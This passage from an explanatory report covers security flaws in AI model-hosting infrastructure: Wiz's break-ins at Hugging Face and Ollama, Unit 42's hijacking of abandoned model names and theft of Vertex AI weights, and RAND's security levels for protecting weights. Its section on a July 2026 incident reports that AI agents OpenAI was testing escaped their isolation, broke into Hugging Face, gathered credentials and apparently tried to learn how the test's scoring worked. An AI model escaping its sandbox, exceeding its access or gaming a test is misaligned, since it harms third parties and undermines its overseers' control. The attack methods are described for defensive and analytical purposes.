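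Luttwak's view therefore holds up reasonably well as advice never to depend on containers alone. Wiz's rule was to "assume a vulnerability" and build at least one strong barrier, such as virtualization, behind the container. DigitalOcean's case is a reason to also keep few valuable credentials on the host, in case an attacker reaches it.

### The objection that these were not AI flaws

A sceptic could reply, with good evidence, that all of this is ordinary cloud security. Wiz called the metadata problem at Hugging Face "fairly common" and had already put the same trick into a public training game. It had also built an exercise around the kind of shared network it found at Replicate, and described the Replicate flaw as "ultimately an isolation issue". Even the NVIDIA toolkit has uses outside AI, such as gaming, as Luttwak noted. None of the attacks depended on how a neural network works, and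 an ordinary hostile program could have done the same damage.

The researchers accept most of this but disagree about what follows. In the interview with TechTarget shortly before the 2024 Black Hat talk, Luttwak said that "AI security is also infrastructure security". A year later Ben-Sasson went further, saying in SiliconANGLE's *Bad code, malicious models and rogue agents* (2025) that it is "first and foremost infrastructure security". They mean that a company's private models and prompts are at risk if the machines that run them are insecure, even if the model itself behaves perfectly. Wiz argued that security teams should prioritize these "old-school" weaknesses because they are a more immediate danger than the futuristic attacks that get more attention.

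Luttwak's version is easy to defend. AI companies adopted unfamiliar tools quickly, accepted programs from strangers in the form of models, and often ran them on shared GPUs, so old mistakes could expose a new kind of valuable data. Ben-Sasson also ranks infrastructure above other risks. The break-ins can't establish that ranking, because the team looked only for weaknesses in infrastructure, which Wiz sells products to protect.

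The contrast between old-school weaknesses and futuristic attacks has also become less clear. Nanos and colleagues recount that in July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. Content in an untrusted dataset ran code on one of Hugging Face's machines, and the agents then collected credentials and moved through several clusters. The security company Elastic called this path "familiar". The researchers had followed much the same path in 2024, starting from a model instead of a dataset.

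## Tampered models, stolen weights and the wider security debate

Someone who breaks into a platform that hosts AI models can copy private models, which breaches their confidentiality, or alter models that other people will run, which breaches their integrity. Anyone may download a public model, so there is no need to steal it, but a tampered copy could reach thousands of users. A private model can be both stolen and tampered with. Theft requires only read access to the weights, while tampering requires write access.

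### Overwriting other customers' applications

Wiz found a serious integrity problem in Spaces, the part of Hugging Face where users host applications, often to demonstrate a model. A user sets up a Space by supplying a Dockerfile, a list of instructions for assembling a container. Hugging Face follows some of these instructions when it builds the container's image, the stored package from which the container starts, and others when the application launches. The Wiz researchers first put their code in the launch instructions, where it ran in a restrictive, isolated environment. They then moved it to the build instructions, which ran somewhere else.

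From there, the code could reach an internal registry where Hugging Face stored finished images. The registry also served other customers, and the researchers could download or overwrite every image available on it.

If an attacker replaces the image of a customer's legitimate application in the registry, the attacker's program will run under the customer's name the next time Hugging Face starts the application from that image. This is a supply-chain attack because the customer and the application's visitors, who have done nothing careless, are exposed through a component they get from someone else.

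Wiz advised requiring authentication for internal registries and limiting access to them. Authentication alone offers little protection if every customer's build job gets a login that opens the whole registry. A build job only needs to write its own customer's images.

### Ollama's unguarded servers

Wiz researchers found the Ollama flaw, CVE-2024-37032, by accident. According to Wiz, they wanted to run a version of Llama 3 that could handle very long inputs, and Ollama seemed the simplest way to do it. Ollama downloads models from a registry, either the official one or a private one that anyone can set up, and the researchers wondered how far it trusted the private ones.

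Each model in a registry has a manifest, a file that lists the model's parts and gives a digest for each. A digest is a fingerprint calculated from a file's contents. Ollama used the digest to decide where to save each part, but did not check that it was a fingerprint. A malicious registry could supply a file location instead, and Ollama would write to that location. An attacker could take control of the server by overwriting the right file. A related trick made the server send out the contents of its files.

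Anyone who could connect to an Ollama server could make it download a hostile model, so the victim did not have to choose one. A standard Linux installation accepted connections only from the same computer, but the Docker version, which runs Ollama in a container, accepted them from anywhere and ran with full administrator rights. The Hacker News reported that Tzadik called the flaw "extremely severe" in Docker installations.

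Wiz reported the flaw on 5 May 2024, and Ollama's developers committed a fix in about four hours. They released the corrected version on 8 May according to Wiz, or 7 May according to The Hacker News. Many users took much longer to install it. When Wiz scanned the internet before publishing, it found more than 1,000 exposed servers, some with private models. In February 2026 a similar scan, LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed*, found 12,269 servers with no login, of which roughly 1,000 still ran versions with the 2024 flaw, 21 months after the fix. Cyera counted about 300,000 exposed servers only three months later, so the scanners probably used different methods, and the figures can't show how fast the number grew.

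Tzadik said that classic mistakes like this one persist even in new software written in modern programming languages. Wiz's post emphasized the missing login more than any single bug. A login keeps strangers from reaching any bugs in the software. Without one, they need no bug to use the owner's expensive GPUs or, according to LeakIX, to copy weights that took months to train.

Ollama's maintainers have repeatedly rejected code that would add a login, arguing that users can put a proxy, a separate program that checks visitors, in front of the server. Wiz also recommended a proxy, which works for those who set one up. LeakIX replied that most people follow the quick-start instructions and never add one, and that the default settings of the Redis and MongoDB databases changed only after attackers had compromised thousands of servers. The exposed servers are good evidence for LeakIX's argument.

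### What supply-chain checks can establish

Luttwak's advice to verify where a model comes from is hard to follow because a model's name doesn't reliably show who uploaded it. Programs usually fetch a Hugging Face model by the author's account name followed by the model's name. Unit 42 found that when an author deletes an account, anyone can register the same account name again. Its fictional example is DentalAI/toothfAIry, a model that finds cavities in dental images. If DentalAI deletes its account, an attacker can register the name and upload a malicious toothfAIry, and every program that still uses the old name will download the new model.

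Users may not notice an interruption. If DentalAI had first transferred the model to another company, Hugging Face would redirect requests for the old name to the new address until the attacker registered that name. Later requests would go to the attacker's version.

Unit 42 tried this on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, whose catalogues still listed models under abandoned author names. The researchers registered such names and uploaded models containing code that connected back to the researchers' own systems. When they deployed these models through each catalogue, they gained access to the environment that ran them. They also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to names an attacker could claim. Google began scanning daily for abandoned models after Unit 42 reported the problem in February 2025, but Unit 42 said anyone who fetched models by name alone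 was still at risk.

The usual checks answer different questions:

| Check | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher's name | The model comes from an account with the expected name | Who controls the account now |
| Digital signature | The holder of a particular secret key approved these exact files | Whether the holder is honest and has kept the key secret |
| Pinned version | The files are the ones the user chose earlier | Whether those files were harmless to begin with |
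| Inventory of components | Which models and software a company uses, and where | Whether they are safe, and whether the list is complete |

Checking the publisher's name cannot detect a reused name, because the name is correct. It is also weak against lookalikes. Protect AI's *Unveiling AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* warns that attackers imitate well-known organizations' names on Hugging Face.

Pinning works much better here. A program can request one specific version of a model by an identifier that depends on its contents. An attacker who takes over the name can't practically make different files with the same identifier, so the download fails and the user finds out. But the user no longer receives improvements automatically, and has to check the pinned version once before relying on it. For sensitive uses, Unit 42 recommends scanning a model and then keeping a copy in the company's own storage.

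A signature helps only if the user's software requires the original publisher's key, because software that accepts any valid signature would also accept the attacker's. An inventory lets a company quickly find which of its products use the abandoned name, though it can't stop the substitution. Compiling one takes some care, since Unit 42 found such names in default settings, documentation and example notebooks.

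Sometimes an attacker substitutes the model after all these choices have been made. Unit 42's *Pickle in the Middle* describes a flaw, since fixed, in Google's software for uploading models to Vertex AI. If a customer didn't specify a storage location, the software generated a predictable name for one and did not check who owned it. An attacker could claim that name first and receive the customer's upload. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the attacker then had about 2.5 seconds to swap the model before Vertex AI read it, and that Unit 42 did this with an automated program. Even a customer who built the model in-house could have ended up running the attacker's code. To catch the swap, Vertex AI would have needed to check a signature or digest immediately before loading the file.

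### Copying private weights

Wiz noted in the abstract of the 2024 talk that the break-ins at AI platforms had given the researchers access to private models and weights.

Unit 42's *ModeLeak* provides independent evidence that one hostile model can copy others. In a test project on Vertex AI, the researchers deployed a model they had altered to give them control of its container. The container's account had only read permissions, but these were enough to download every other model deployed in the project. The researchers could also copy adapters, the extra weights a company produces when it trains an existing language model on its own data. Google's interface had greyed out the export button for such models, but the underlying storage was still readable. Google has fixed this flaw as well.

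This attack stayed within one customer's project, while Wiz's work concerned access across customers. The likely victim is a company that downloads a poisoned public model and deploys it next to its own private ones. An attacker can therefore steal private weights by tampering with a public model.

The American policy research organization RAND (2024) published a widely discussed framework for preventing such theft. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal the weights of a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time). The list includes incorrect configuration, flaws in machine-learning software and deliberate compromise of the AI supply chain, all relevant to the Wiz and Unit 42 findings.

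RAND then defined five security levels. A developer can probably stop amateurs at SL1, criminal syndicates and disloyal employees at SL3, and top-priority operations by the world's most capable attackers at SL5. SL3 calls for an inventory of software and as little outside code as possible in any program that handles the weights. A company that loaded a stranger's model package on the machine running such a program would fall well short of SL3.

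SL4 adds hardware that limits how fast data can leave the place where the weights are stored. The limit relies on frontier models being large. At one megabyte per second, a thief would need more than 11 days to copy a terabyte of weights, which gives the defenders time to notice. Copying a 100-megabyte adapter would take only 100 seconds, so the limit is much less useful to customers of a hosting platform, whose private models may be small.

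RAND wrote for frontier developers only about theft and deliberately left out integrity, so its report largely does not cover the Spaces registry or the reused names, except where tampering leads to theft. Wiz's posts on Hugging Face and Ollama do not mention RAND's security levels, and Tzadik does not appear to have taken a public position on them.

Outsiders cannot easily judge how well developers meet these levels. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the AI safety organization FAR.AI, estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, but noted that no company states this publicly. Several companies had voluntary policies that tied security to a model's capabilities, but RAND found in 2024 that these policies did not yet contain concrete security plans.

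The European Union's AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for general-purpose models that pose what it calls systemic risk, and for their physical infrastructure. California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights from both unauthorized modification and unauthorized transfer, but lets them choose the measures.

The techniques that developers use to build better models are also worth stealing. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended RAND's framework to cover them. They are harder to protect than weights because they are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories. A developer can keep weights on a few guarded servers, but its researchers have to discuss their methods to do their work.

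### The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were AI models that carry out long tasks by themselves. OpenAI was testing their hacking skills with some of their usual safeguards turned off (OpenAI, 2026). The models could install software through an internal download service but had no direct internet access. They found a previously unknown flaw in that service and used it to reach the internet and break into Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes the incident mainly to a research prototype that the company never meant to release.

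The agents should also have been isolated from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them exchanged messages through the download service, which did not separate its users' activity. About 700 joined the attack. Wiz had found a similar fault at Replicate.

OpenAI wrote that the models were trying to get the test's solutions, but METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, concluded that they were mostly trying to learn how the scoring program worked. METR's account is probably better, because its investigators had about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and reasoning, though they relied heavily on AI, which they warned was often unreliable, to analyse them. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Hugging Face also softened its wording about answer keys.

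Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the agents got in through a malicious dataset. The software that processed the dataset could execute parts of it, so Hugging Face faced the same problem Tzadik and his colleagues had described for models, even though people are more likely to think of a dataset as passive information. The company closed the routes that the dataset had used.

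The damage was limited. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a summary in which Hugging Face said the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that seemed to relate to the test. The company found no tampering with public models and checked that its published software was clean. But it also said the agents had moved into the systems that manage its source code. The agents were trying to cheat on a test, and an intruder with similar access who wanted to poison popular software might have done much more harm.

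### Finding flaws with AI

Tzadik has also used AI to find flaws in GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. According to Wiz's *Hacking GitHub with a Semicolon & Claude with Sagi Tzadik*, a 2026 podcast page, he had a promising lead for two years but did not pursue it. He had GitHub's programs only in compiled form, which computers can run but people find very hard to read, and analysing them by hand would have taken months. He then connected Anthropic's model Claude to his analysis software and finished in 48 hours.

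The resulting discovery was CVE-2026-3854, a flaw that let anyone with permission to upload code to a GitHub repository run commands on GitHub's own servers. GitHub fixed it within six hours of the report and found no sign that anyone had exploited it, according to tl;dr sec's *AI Auto Exploiting Vulnerabilities, GitHub RCE, Autonomous Cloud Hacking Agent*. Wiz's *Securing GitHub* describes it as one of the first critical flaws found with AI in programs whose source code is not public.

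One case can't support the podcast page's conclusion that security by obscurity, or relying on attackers not knowing how a system works, is "officially dead". Tzadik is an expert who already knew where to look, and the estimate of months is Wiz's own. GitHub also sells a version that customers run themselves, which gives researchers a copy to study, while a platform that runs only on its owner's machines is harder to examine.

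Still, studying a hidden system has clearly become easier. OpenAI drew a similar lesson from the July intrusion, writing that advanced models can find new ways into real systems without seeing the source code. Even in 2024, the secret name of Hugging Face's cluster delayed Wiz's researchers only briefly.
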